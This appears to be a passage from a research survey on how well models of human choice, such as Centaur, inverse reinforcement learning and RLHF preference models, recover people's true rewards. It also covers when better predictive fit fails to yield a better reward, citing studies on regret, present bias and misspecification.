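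Others object that even perfect prediction wouldn't make Centaur a theory of how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it would probably model any data with some statistical regularity, human or not. Binz and colleagues had run a related test with a game in which participants predicted the moves of either people or an artificial agent. Like the original participants, Centaur predicted people well (64% correct) and the agent badly (35%). This shows only that a model trained on human data doesn't automatically fit other data. Someone could presumably fine-tune the same model on the agent's moves.

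### Smaller models and newer experiments

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, examined the shortcut question across more tasks. They fine-tuned 14 smaller language models on Psych-101 and found that one with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants. They then removed different kinds of information from 27 experiments and measured how much of the predictive gain over guessing remained, averaged over eight of the models.

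| Information given to the model | Gain over guessing that remained |
|---|---|
| Full text | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Details of stimuli and feedback replaced by generic words | −12% |
| Choice history only | −26% |

The last two conditions also kept a minimal list of the available actions. These results confirm Liu and Ding's finding that instructions matter little, but the models do depend on what people saw and what feedback they got. Oh and Gobet found that history alone worked for the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, but not on average.

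A score below guessing means that the models put high probability on wrong choices. The altered texts were unlike anything in their training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar text rather than the missing information. The test shows what these models rely on, but researchers would have to train a model on choice history alone to find out how well it can predict behavior.

Oh and Gobet's models differed much more in loss on new experiments than on familiar ones. The losses of the eight models ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537 on new participants in familiar experiments, but from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 experiments outside the training data, where larger models did better. On familiar experiments, all 14 fine-tuned models beat the best model that wasn't fine-tuned, but only three did so on the new experiments. So training on people's choices doesn't guarantee better predictions when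 the task changes.

The new experiments came from Psych-201, a successor dataset with 208,021 participants. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced the dataset and used it to test Centaur again. The paper doesn't address the shortcut argument, but it found that Centaur predicted people better than the original Llama on tasks outside Centaur's training data, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). A model that had learned only the quirks of particular experiments would be unlikely to improve on new tasks, although a general tendency to predict repetition could still help.

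### How much data favors which model

A reward helps prediction when it describes behavior with fewer numbers than a direct model needs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise for a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ features. If the model is right and actions have predictable consequences, then with $n$ demonstrations the fitted model's expected loss on a new demonstration exceeds the best possible loss by about

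$$\frac{d}{2n}$$

nats. This is the same cost of $k/2$ nats for $k$ parameters, spread over the sample, that appears in the argument for AIC. Earlier work that they cite found that the error of behavior cloning shrinks at the same rate, $d/n$, when the log probabilities of actions depend on $d$ features. Neither method is inherently more economical with data. Ignoring the cost of computation, they conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is preferable when a few reward weights can reproduce the behavior but the policy itself is hard to describe. Behavior cloning is preferable when a simple policy fits and no reward in the chosen class produces it.

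With a wrong rationality model, part of the error never goes away. Suppose a reward model has 5 weights, and even the best weights lose 0.05 nats per demonstration because people don't choose in the way it assumes. A direct model has 50 parameters and can match people exactly. If we apply the formula to both, their excess losses are:

| Demonstrations | Reward model | Direct model |
|---|---|---|
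| 100 | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| 450 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 5,000 | 0.051 | 0.005 |

The reward model predicts better than the direct model up to 450 demonstrations and worse after that. If the reward model's permanent error were ten times as large, the direct model would match it after about 45 demonstrations, though the formula is rough for such small samples. This is consistent with the result in four-in-a-row, where neural networks overtook the planner after training on millions of games.

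The theory makes several assumptions that human data may not meet. The modeler has to know how actions change the situation, and the data must be sufficient to identify the weights. The theory also assumes that people choose actions by softmax with soft values and a fixed temperature. If they choose in some other way, the fit still approaches the best model in the class at a similar rate, but that model may be poor. The demonstrations must also be independent and come from a single policy that depends only on the current situation and time. Overcooked players violate this if each has lasting habits.

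The reward model has its clearest advantage in a new layout, because the reward stays the same while the best actions change. Laidlaw and Dragan could compute a new policy distribution for each kitchen from the rules alone, while behavior cloning needs either new recordings or features that carry over from one kitchen to another. Their main test didn't measure this advantage because it used recordings relevant to the tested kitchens. A self-driving car at an unfamiliar junction faces the harder problem of predicting behavior without such recordings.

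Long tasks can favor a reward model for a similar reason. A cook fetches ingredients, fills a pot and collects a dish to deliver one soup. A single reward for delivery can explain all these steps, while a direct model has to learn what people do at each stage. A long task doesn't give the reward model this advantage if a simple rule predicts each step, because a direct model can learn that rule just as easily. A reward model that gets people's planning wrong may also make mistakes at every stage.

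In all these cases the advantage comes from restrictions on the reward. Without them, the reward can encode the probability of each action, as in Rawat and Rust's extreme example. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that fitting such a reward is equivalent to behavior cloning, even in a finite sample, so it has no predictive advantage over the direct model.

### What a win or a tie says about the reward

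When a direct model predicts better from the same information, the reward model has missed some structure in people's behavior, but the score doesn't show whether the fault lies in the reward or in the rationality model. Overcooked is unusually informative here because Laidlaw and Dragan kept the reward fixed and changed only the rationality model. That change brought the predictions close to those of behavior cloning, so closing most of the gap didn't require a different reward. Even so, people may pause because they react slowly, which belongs in the rationality model, or because they dislike effort, which belongs in the reward. The game's official score doesn't rule out either explanation.

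Binz and colleagues used Centaur to look for missing structure in a task where people chose between two products, each with positive or negative ratings from four experts. They started with a rule, generated by another language model, in which people count the positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. Its AIC was 181.7, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better). They then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. Blending the two parts of the rule reduced its AIC to 71.7.

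The improved model still has two interpretations. Counting ratings gives all four experts a weight of 1, while following the best expert corresponds to weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the blend averages these weights equally, the result is 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. This could mean that people combine two mental shortcuts, which is a claim about how they think, or that they value the experts' opinions in those proportions, which is a claim about their reward. Both descriptions give the same probability for every choice, so Centaur's predictions can't help us choose between them.

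A reward model and a direct model can also tie when people aren't pursuing the reward at all. Someone who has memorized a routine for making soup may act exactly like someone who works out each step from the goal. As long as the kitchen stays the same, the two models can predict either person equally well. If a blocked path made the routine inefficient, a person pursuing the reward would look for another way to deliver the soup, while a person following the routine would be slower to change. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to change the kitchen and see which model still predicts what each person does.

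## Tasks with a known reward: does better fit mean a better reward?

Researchers can check whether a better-fitting model has inferred the reward more accurately only if they already know the reward. To know it, they can teach people a reward before recording their choices, or program simulated people to pursue one.

### Two ways to judge a short drive

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people a delivery game through instructions and practice games, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments of play. The player drives a van around a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs $1 on plain road and $2 on brick. Moving onto a roadblock costs another $1, and moving onto a coin returns $1. The game ends when the van reaches its destination, which earns $50, or hits a sheep, which costs $50. The final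 dataset has 1,812 answers from 50 people.

Knowing the reward isn't enough to predict these answers, because a segment usually stops before the game ends. The modeler also needs a rule for judging unfinished play. Most researchers use partial return, the sum of the rewards within the segment. Knox and colleagues proposed regret, which measures how much the segment reduced the best total the player could still achieve:

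$$\text{regret} = V(s_{\text{start}}) - \left[R + V(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the partial return and $V(s)$ is the most the van can earn from position $s$ onward. Perfect play has a regret of zero. Both models apply a softmax to the difference between the two segments, so they model error in the same way.

Suppose the van is six moves from its destination on plain road, with two coins just behind it. The most it can earn from there is $45, because five moves cost $1 each and the sixth earns $50. In one segment, the van drives three cells toward the destination. In the other, it backs onto the nearer coin, moves to the farther one and returns to the nearer. Coins stay in place when the van passes, so all three of these moves land on a coin and cost nothing.

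| Segment | Partial return | Value of final position | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toward the destination | −3 | 48 | 0 |
| Back and forth over the coins | 0 | 44 | 1 |

At a temperature of 1, the partial-return model predicts that 95% of people will prefer the coins. The regret model predicts that 73% will prefer the drive toward the destination.

### Which model fit people better, and which found the better reward

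Knox and colleagues first compared the models' fit using the taught reward, so each model had only one free parameter, the scale of the reward. In ten-fold cross-validation, the loss per answer was 0.620 nats for partial return and 0.573 for regret, compared with 0.693 for guessing. They chose many pairs on which the models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller on randomly chosen pairs. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the segment that did more to improve the van's position, which supports regret without assuming softmax.

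They then used each model to infer six reward weights from people's answers alone. To score an inferred reward, they computed the best way to play under it and measured how much that play would earn under the taught reward. A score of 0 means no better than moving at random, and 1 means perfect play. The regret model, which fit people better, also found the better reward, mainly when data were scarce. With samples of 18 to 90 answers, it passed 0.9 more often than the other model. With about 180 answers or more, both models always scored above 0.9, although the regret model's scores were nearly always a little higher.

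When Knox and colleagues tested the inferred rewards on 100 other maps with the same costs and prizes, the difference between the models was not statistically significant.

Better fit may not explain the regret model's whole advantage either. In simulations on 100 maps, each model learned from answers it had generated, so each was the correct model of its data. With 30 answers per map, the regret model still led to near-optimal play on 83 maps, compared with 73 for the partial return model. With 3,000 answers, the counts were 96 and 91. The regret model may therefore have done better with human answers partly because it can recover more about the reward.

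A third model fit people best, with a loss of 0.548. It gives separate weights to the value of the starting position, the partial return and the value of the final position. People gave the starting position only about half the weight it has in the regret model. The paper's appendix doesn't make clear whether the comparison of inferred rewards included this third model. If it did, the reward inferred with the best-fitting model was no better than the one inferred with regret.

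### The same fit with a useless reward

Knox and colleagues collected the answers in two stages. With the first 1,437 answers, the regret model's reward scored 0.999 and the partial-return model's scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random.

The cause was a constant that the answers could not determine. Suppose the modeler adds $2 to the reward for every move. Both three-move segments then gain $6, so the partial-return model makes the same predictions. But a move on plain road now earns $1 instead of costing $1, and the best plan is to drive around forever. The two rewards would get the same held-out score on any set of pairs of equally long segments. Regret does not have this problem, because the extra $2 changes which moves are best.

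Knox and colleagues ran the second stage only to help the partial-return model. It included pairs in which one segment reached the end of the game early and so contained fewer moves. When they removed just those pairs from the full dataset, the score returned to −12.7.

A very flexible reward creates another kind of tie. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the case where people judge by regret but the modeler assumes they judge by partial return. A segment's regret is the sum of its moves' regrets. If the modeler can give every move in every position its own reward, she can set each reward to minus that move's regret. The partial return of any segment then equals minus its regret, so the two models give every answer the same probability.

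The reward inferred this way is zero for each best move and negative for all others, so it already contains the results of planning. It would produce good play on the same map, but if the destination moved, it would still be highest for driving to the old one. The six weights in the delivery game were too few to represent such a reward.

It can also be a mistake to assume that people judge by regret. Knox and colleagues fitted the regret model to simulated answers based on partial return, and it did worse than the partial return model did when fitted to answers based on regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) gives an example in which the same mistake leads to a reward that conflicts with what people want. It proposes a model that adds the person's own estimate of the final position's value to the partial return. Partial return is the special case in which that estimate is always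 zero, so this model can also recover a suitable reward from people who judge by partial return.

### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same game but tried to change people's answers instead of the model. In one experiment, about 40 people saw each segment's partial return on the screen, about 40 saw its regret, and about 40 saw neither. Showing people either number made their answers fit the corresponding model better. The rewards inferred from their answers also led to near-optimal play more often than the control group's, except at the largest sample size, where the partial-return group only matched the control group.

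A second experiment gave a different result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to judge by partial return and ten to judge by regret, and gave another ten no such training. Fit improved in both trained groups. The inferred rewards also improved in the regret group, but in the partial-return group they did not improve and were comparatively poor.

One possible reason is that people who apply partial return without error reveal only which total is larger. Suppose a gamble wins $11 or loses $10 with equal probability, and the alternative pays nothing. Someone comparing the outcomes always prefers the win to nothing, and nothing to the loss. She would give the same answers if the prize were $9, although the gamble would then lose money on average. Occasional mistakes help the modeler estimate how far apart two totals are, because people make more mistakes when the totals are close.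 This can't be the full explanation, because people who saw the totals on the screen also followed partial return more closely, yet their answers led to better rewards. Chance may also have played a part, since each trained group had only ten people.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, accept a worse fit by giving less weight to answers that a language model judges to be biased. In a test on simulated answers, three-quarters of which favored a biased response over the correct one, the resulting model chose correct responses more often than one trained in the standard way.

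### How much harm can a small error in the human model do?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether a nearly correct model of human behavior guarantees a nearly correct inferred reward. They computed the model's error with the true reward, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure of lost log score that Kuperwajs and colleagues used for four-in-a-row.

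Their main negative result covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they can construct a person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. This happens even though each recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

In an example adapted from theirs, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest at an unknown number $\theta$. She picks 0.99 once, so a softmax model infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But suppose that if $\theta$ is almost zero, she becomes a billion times more likely to pick from an interval around 0.99 that is a trillionth wide. Her choice is then much better evidence that $\theta$ is near zero than that it is near 1.

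Ignoring the quirk lowers the softmax model's log-likelihood by only about 0.01 nats per decision, because she would pick from that interval about once in 1,700 decisions. The example therefore depends on an unlikely record as well as a contrived person. A longer record would contain more small numbers than large ones and would correct the mistake. Hong and colleagues also consider such cases unlikely in practice.

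### When the reward error stays bounded

Hong and colleagues' positive result requires strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward weight increases, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. The log score then has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola. With plenty of data, the main argument takes three steps:

1. The fitted weights are at the peak. If the true weights are a distance $d$ away, they score at least $c\,d^2/2$ lower, where $c$ measures how sharp the peak is.
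2. No model scores better on average than the person's true choice probabilities.
3. The assumed model with the true weights must therefore fall short of the best possible score by at least $c\,d^2/2$.

If $D$ is that shortfall, which is the same as the human model's error, then

$$d^2 \le \frac{2D}{c}$$

$D$ is the shortfall with the true weights, but a modeler who doesn't know the reward can observe only the score with the fitted weights, which is at least as good as the score with the true ones. A wrong model with wrong weights may predict almost perfectly even when $D$ is large, so a good held-out score doesn't guarantee a small reward error.

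The condition can also fail in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is best if an unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not if it is in between. Seeing someone go up is then evidence for both low and high values, so the log score can have two peaks.

For some biases, Hong and colleagues also bound $D$ itself. If a person's discount factor is $\beta'$ and the model assumes $\beta$, their bound for a task with $m$ actions and a largest reward of $R_{\max}$ is

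$$D \le \frac{2\,m\,R_{\max}\,|\beta-\beta'|}{(1-\beta)(1-\beta')}$$

This bound is too loose to be useful in their grid tasks, which have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a short-sighted person with a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 1,200 nats per decision, while guessing evenly among the five actions has a loss of 1.61 nats. The case that better fit means a better reward in practice therefore depends on their experiments.

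### Simulated biases and human landings

Hong and colleagues simulated people moving around a grid with a large distant reward and a smaller, nearer one. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were short-sighted. The researchers inferred the size of the distant reward using a model that assumed unbiased softmax choice. In three layouts, the inferred reward became steadily less accurate as the bias grew, with no sign that a small bias could cause a very large error.

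They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward parameter was the pad's position. Some simulated players misjudged the power of their engines, and others had not finished learning the game. All these experiments inferred a single number, so one error could mask another less easily than in a reward with many weights.

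In the human test, ten people played a simplified version of the lander game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one network to imitate all ten players and treated it as the true human policy. They then formed the assumed model by mixing this policy with a near-optimal one. As they increased the human policy's share of the mix, the inferred pad position became more accurate.

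This result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a test on real modeling practice would be. The assumed model improved by including more of the policy it was meant to describe, so it was certain to end up correct. Researchers usually improve a model by adding a plausible mechanism, which may fix some predictions for the wrong reason.

### Assuming softmax when people are biased

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how much reward inference suffers when the modeler assumes softmax choice but the person has some other bias. They used only simulated people, because an experimenter can't choose a real person's biases or observe her reward directly. Some simulated people overestimated their control over events, and others were too optimistic, felt losses more strongly than gains, or planned only a few steps ahead.

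Chan and colleagues gave each problem in their main test 64 possible rewards, and scored each inference by the negative log of the probability it gave to the true reward. A modeler who saw no behavior would give each reward a probability of 1/64, for a loss of 4.16 nats. Assuming softmax often led to much worse inferences than using the correct bias, and it could be worse than ignoring the behavior.

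Behavior can mislead the modeler this badly because small errors accumulate. Suppose the only two possible rewards start out equally likely, so the initial loss is 0.69 nats. If each of ten actions seems twice as likely under the wrong reward, the odds in its favor reach 1,024 to 1, and the loss rises to 6.93 nats. More data of the same kind would make the modeler even more confident in the wrong reward.

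In one example, a person can reach a small reward nearby or a larger one farther away. She plans at most four steps ahead, so she doesn't consider the larger reward and goes to the smaller one. A modeler who assumes softmax choices with full planning concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

Chan and colleagues fixed the softmax temperature instead of fitting it, which may have exaggerated the damage. A higher temperature would have made the modeler less confident in the wrong reward, but it wouldn't have explained why the person ignored the distant reward. They also found that assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often gave better inferences than assuming softmax. For short-sighted people, even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness did too.

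### Why some biases make rewards easier to infer

A perfectly rational person can reveal very little about her reward. Suppose one option is worth nothing and another is worth 1, 2 or 3. A perfect maximizer always takes the better option, so her choices don't show how much it is worth. A softmax chooser with a temperature of 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, depending on its value, so enough choices will reveal the value.

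Choices that are easier to predict can therefore reveal less about the reward. A model can predict the perfect maximizer with certainty, for a log score of zero, without learning the option's value. The softmax chooser's choices do reveal that value, but if it is 1, no model can average better than −0.58 per choice when predicting them.

Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in simulated driving. A driver wanted to keep up her speed while merging into a lane with two slower cars, and the modeler had to infer which of four weights she put on speed. Giving the four weights equal probability yields a loss of 1.386 nats. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the modeler's loss was 1.383, because the driver merged in much the same way whatever the weight. When she planned only three steps ahead, the loss fell to 0.690, because a driver who put enough weight on speed left the road to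 overtake, while the others merged. The modeler knew exactly how far ahead each driver planned, which a modeler of real drivers would not.

### Fit and reward quality compared

| Study | Source of the behavior | Comparison | Did better fit bring a better reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knox and colleagues | People | Regret or partial return | Yes on the taught map, mainly with few answers; no clear difference on other maps |
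| Knox and colleagues | Simulated answers | Correct or incorrect judging rule | Yes |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | People | Shown partial return or regret, or neither | Yes, except for a tie at the largest sample for partial return |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | People | Trained to use regret, or not | Yes |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | People | Trained to use partial return, or not | No |
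| Hong and colleagues | Simulated biases | More or less accurate human model | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | Network imitating ten people | More or less accurate human model | Yes |
| Chan and colleagues | Simulated biases | Correct bias or softmax | Yes, often by a wide margin |

In all these comparisons, the researchers either measured fit using the true reward or knew which model had produced the behavior. An ordinary modeler has to compare models after finding the best-fitting reward for each. That is a harder test, because distorting the reward can improve a wrong model's score.

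### Did people adopt the reward they learned?

The results from human players also depend on the players pursuing the reward in the instructions. Knox and colleagues paid everyone a flat $5, so participants had no financial reason to care about the van's profits in the game. Knox and colleagues removed 58 of the 143 participants for doing too poorly on questions about the rules, and another 35 who passed but at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. They treated that preference as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention, which is reasonable, but this filter would also remove people who understood the rules and didn't care about the score. The remaining 50 may have followed the taught reward more closely than most people would.

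Even attentive players may care about things the taught reward leaves out, just as Overcooked players may dislike effort that the official score ignores. Suppose a participant judges segments by partial return but also enjoys getting closer to the destination. If her enjoyment equals the change in the best total she can still earn, she will give the same answers as someone who judges by regret and cares only about the taught reward. The regret model would predict both people equally well, but the taught reward would be the wrong standard for judging what a model inferred about the first participant.

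The lander data are similarly ambiguous. Hong and colleagues attribute the early crashes to players misjudging gravity, but a player who cared little about reaching the pad might also come down short of it. Paying players according to their score would give them more reason to adopt the stated reward, but it wouldn't remove their other preferences.

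## How a flexible account of error can hide a wrong reward

When modelers estimate people's errors along with their reward, a wrong account of one can make up for a wrong account of the other. Two invented examples show how this can happen even when every model fits perfectly.

### Do drivers avoid the school or lose concentration there?

Suppose road A is always one minute faster than road B. Drivers take A 88% of the time at ordinary junctions, but only 62% of the time where A passes a school.

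One modeler infers that drivers gain 2 for each minute saved and lose 1.5 for passing a school, at a temperature of 1. The log odds of taking A are then 2 at ordinary junctions and 0.5 near schools, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 62%. Another modeler supposes that drivers care only about time but get distracted near schools, where the temperature rises to 4. The log odds there are 2/4, which is also 0.5.

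Both models give every recorded choice the same probability. They will tie on any number of held-out trips and give the same results on every predictive check, as long as the new trips involve the same two kinds of junction. They disagree about other junctions:

| Road A | School penalty | Higher temperature near schools |
|---|---|---|
| Saves one minute, no school | 88% | 88% |
| Saves one minute, passes a school | 62% | 62% |
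| Saves two minutes, passes a school | 92% | 73% |
| Saves no time, passes a school | 18% | 50% |

If drivers do dislike the school, each choice at the last kind of junction favors the penalty model by 0.22 nats on average. Fourteen such choices would typically favor it by about 20 to 1. But if only one held-out choice in a hundred comes from such a junction, the average advantage over all held-out choices is about 0.002 nats, which is easy to dismiss.

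The two models also lead to different advice. Under the penalty model, a navigation app should avoid the school unless road A saves more than 45 seconds. If drivers are only distracted, it should recommend A whenever A saves any time. Temperatures that vary from road to road, as in the Borlänge models, allow this kind of substitution. Unobserved types of people, like those in Keane and Wolpin's career model, can also allow it.

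### Present bias or a taste for having things now?

In the second example, people take a small immediate reward over a larger later one 80% of the time. When both rewards are delayed by the same amount, they choose the larger one 80% of the time. Economists often explain such reversals with present bias, which multiplies the value of everything that isn't immediate by a factor $\beta$ below 1.

With $\beta = 0.5$, a temperature of 1 and no other discounting, rewards of 5.55 and 8.32 fit exactly. When only the larger reward is delayed, it is worth 4.16, so the smaller one leads by 1.39 and is chosen 80% of the time. When both are delayed, they are worth 2.77 and 4.16, so the larger one leads by the same 1.39.

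A model without present bias fits equally well, with both models scoring −0.50 nats per choice. In this model, the larger reward is worth 1.39 more than the smaller one, and getting a reward immediately adds 2.77.

Suppose an adviser offers to lock in the larger reward in advance. If we leave aside the random part of her choices, the present-biased person values the lock at 4.16. She values an open choice at 3.05, because she expects to give in 80% of the time, so she gains 1.11 from the lock. The person who enjoys immediacy would lose 1.11 from the same lock, because she would probably have chosen the bonus.

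A present bias of 0.5 isn't special either. Any $\beta$ between 0 and 1 fits both percentages if the rewards are

$$r_{\text{small}} = \frac{2\ln 4}{1-\beta}, \qquad r_{\text{large}} = r_{\text{small}} + \frac{\ln 4}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the rewards are 27.7 and 29.3. The larger is only 6% higher than the smaller, compared with 50% higher when $\beta = 0.5$.

Real choices show a similar pattern. Columbia University's *Time Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, describes thirsty people choosing between some juice and twice as much juice five minutes later. They chose the smaller amount 60% of the time when it was immediate, but only 30% when it was 20 minutes away. These figures imply a present bias of about 0.40 if twice the juice is twice as good, but about 0.77 if it is only 20% better.

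### What it takes to identify present bias

In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) prove a general version of this result for people who foresee their own present bias. Once the modeler fixes the reward of one option at zero, then for each combination of present bias and ordinary discount factor $\delta$, exactly one set of rewards reproduces the choices.

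As with Rust's bus engines, a change in the rewards can offset any change in the discounting. The proof starts at the last period, where there is no future value to discount, and works backward. At each earlier period, the modeler subtracts the discounted value of the future from the log odds and treats the remainder as reward.

Modelers need restrictions on the rewards to narrow down the discounting. An exclusion restriction assumes that two situations offer the same immediate reward but different futures, so any difference in choices must come from how people value the future. Even without present bias, one such restriction may leave several possible discount factors, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) show in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Abbring and colleagues find that two restrictions usually leave a finite number of pairs $(\beta, \delta)$ when people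 have present bias. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) gives conditions that leave only one pair.

Even then, ordinary samples may not be enough. In the simulations by Abbring and colleagues, the data determined the product $\beta\delta$ precisely, but determined $\beta$ and $\delta$ individually much less precisely, because the two are nearly interchangeable in the equations.

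The two-reward example has a similar problem. If each reward is equally enjoyable whenever it arrives, asking people to choose between the two when both are immediate reveals the present bias $\beta$. A present bias of 0.5 predicts that 94% will take the larger reward, and 0.9 predicts 82%. The model with a fixed bonus for immediacy predicts 80%, so telling it apart from a mild present bias would take more than a thousand choices. A model with a bonus proportional to the reward predicts exactly the same choices as present bias, so no number of choices could tell the two apart.

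Putting off a task isn't clear evidence of present bias either. *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices* (Heidhues and Strack, 2021) considers people who must finish a task by a deadline and whose net benefit from doing it varies randomly from day to day. If people become steadily more likely to finish as the deadline approaches, any time preferences can explain the data with some distribution of benefits.

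A person can also change her plan without being inconsistent. Suppose that on Friday a small immediate reward turns out to be better by 1 with probability 80%, and a larger later one turns out to be better by 10 with probability 20%. On Monday, when she doesn't yet know which will happen, she prefers the larger reward because it is better by 1.2 on average. On Friday, once she knows, she takes the smaller one 80% of the time.

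*Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2026) examines such changes and shows that, for preferences with a single peak, reversals rule out time consistency only if the later ranking is always the opposite of the earlier one. Inconsistency is easier to detect when people can put a price on their preferences. In the example, the consistent person would pay 1.2 for the larger reward on Monday and an average of 1.2 on Friday, counting any amount she would pay to avoid it as negative. A present-biased person's average would be lower on Friday.

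Answers collected on a single day can't show whether a person's plans will change. *Time Consistency* (Halevy, 2015) separated the two kinds of reversal in an experiment and found that at least half of the subjects were time consistent.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead at whether people choose to restrict their own future options. This is promising because the two models in the example predict opposite responses to the lock. But someone who doesn't foresee her present bias wouldn't want the lock either.

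### Neither behavior nor simplicity separates reward from planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the problem in its most general form in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" to mean a rationality model, the rule that turns a reward into behavior. If any planner is possible, any reward can explain any behavior, because the planner can ignore the reward and produce that behavior.

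The drivers near the school could therefore have any of these rewards:

| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Saving time and avoiding schools | Softmax choice |
| Nothing matters | A fixed habit of taking road A 88% or 62% of the time |
| The log probability of each action | Softmax choice that ignores the future |
| Wasting time and passing schools | Softmax choice in which worse options are more likely |

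The last row reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner. Data from more kinds of junction wouldn't expose the reversal, because this pair also predicts 18% where road A saves no time. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever an adviser does, some reward consistent with the behavior makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible.

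The obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They argue that this doesn't help, in three steps:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward that fit, and run them to produce the behavior.
2. Turn that behavior into a fixed habit and set the reward to zero.
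3. Both operations need only short programs, so the empty reward is almost as simple as the simplest explanation of any kind.

Reversing both signs also takes only a short program, so simplicity can't reliably distinguish a reward from its opposite.

They then argue, less formally, that a reasonable explanation is more complex than these empty ones because it must specify every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's view can change over time.

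This last step is the most disputed. In the published reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer objected that an earlier version assumed the extra complexity without justifying it. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the reply, but still saw little new in the theorem about unrestricted planners. Another reviewer complained that the paper had no human data and noted that existing methods often perform well in practice despite the ambiguity.

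The informal argument also does not rule out that real preferences and biases are the simplest way to generate human behavior. In that case the empty explanations would be slightly longer than the true one, since step 1 builds them from the simplest explanation.

Similar tricks work in physics, where the laws could just be a list of everything that happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that when two physical theories always make the same predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one we use. But the choice matters for preferences, because someone who wants to help the drivers has to act on the reward, and the reversed reward would send those drivers slowly past every school.

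The sign reversal seems the strongest part of the argument, because it doesn't depend on how complex people are. Modelers can also easily exclude it by assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann would call this a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what people want or how rational they are that can't be learned from observation alone. Their result shows that some such assumption is necessary, but not that the ones modelers usually make are bad.

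### Which errors softmax models tolerate

Modelers usually restrict the planner, most often to softmax. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) study how far people can depart from softmax before a modeler who assumes softmax infers the wrong reward, even with unlimited data. Their answer depends on how accurate the inferred reward must be.

If the inferred reward only has to identify the best actions, softmax with hard values works whenever people take the best action more often than any other, whatever form their errors otherwise take. In the school example, suppose drivers care only about time but the modeler wrongly infers a school penalty. The inferred reward still favors road A at every recorded junction, but it favors the wrong road at a new junction where A saves half a minute. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only the environment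 where the modeler collected the data.

Present-biased people don't meet the condition. With $\beta = 0.5$, they take the smaller immediate reward 80% of the time, even though the larger later one is better when we judge by the undiscounted rewards. A modeler who assumes softmax without present bias will infer that the smaller reward is better.

If the reward has to rank every possible policy correctly, the only acceptable error in a softmax model is a wrong temperature, and the true temperature must be the same in every situation, so it can't rise near schools, for example. Likewise, the only acceptable error in a maximum causal entropy model is a wrong noise parameter. No error is acceptable in a model of perfect choice by either standard.

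None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about where actions lead. The discount factor is a particular concern because very different values can fit almost equally well, as they did for Rust's bus engines.

### How a small error can reverse the inferred reward

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that an error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to an inferred reward that is not similar to the true one. In 2023, Skalse and Abate had expected a slightly wrong discount factor to give a similar reward.

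Suppose we add 990 to a driver's reward for entering a street and subtract 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.99 the two amounts cancel, so the change affects no choices, whatever the original reward. At 0.98 they leave a gain of 10, which could outweigh everything else the driver cares about. If the modeler assumes 0.99 but the true factor is 0.98, rewards that fit equally well can therefore rank the driver's routes very differently at the true factor.

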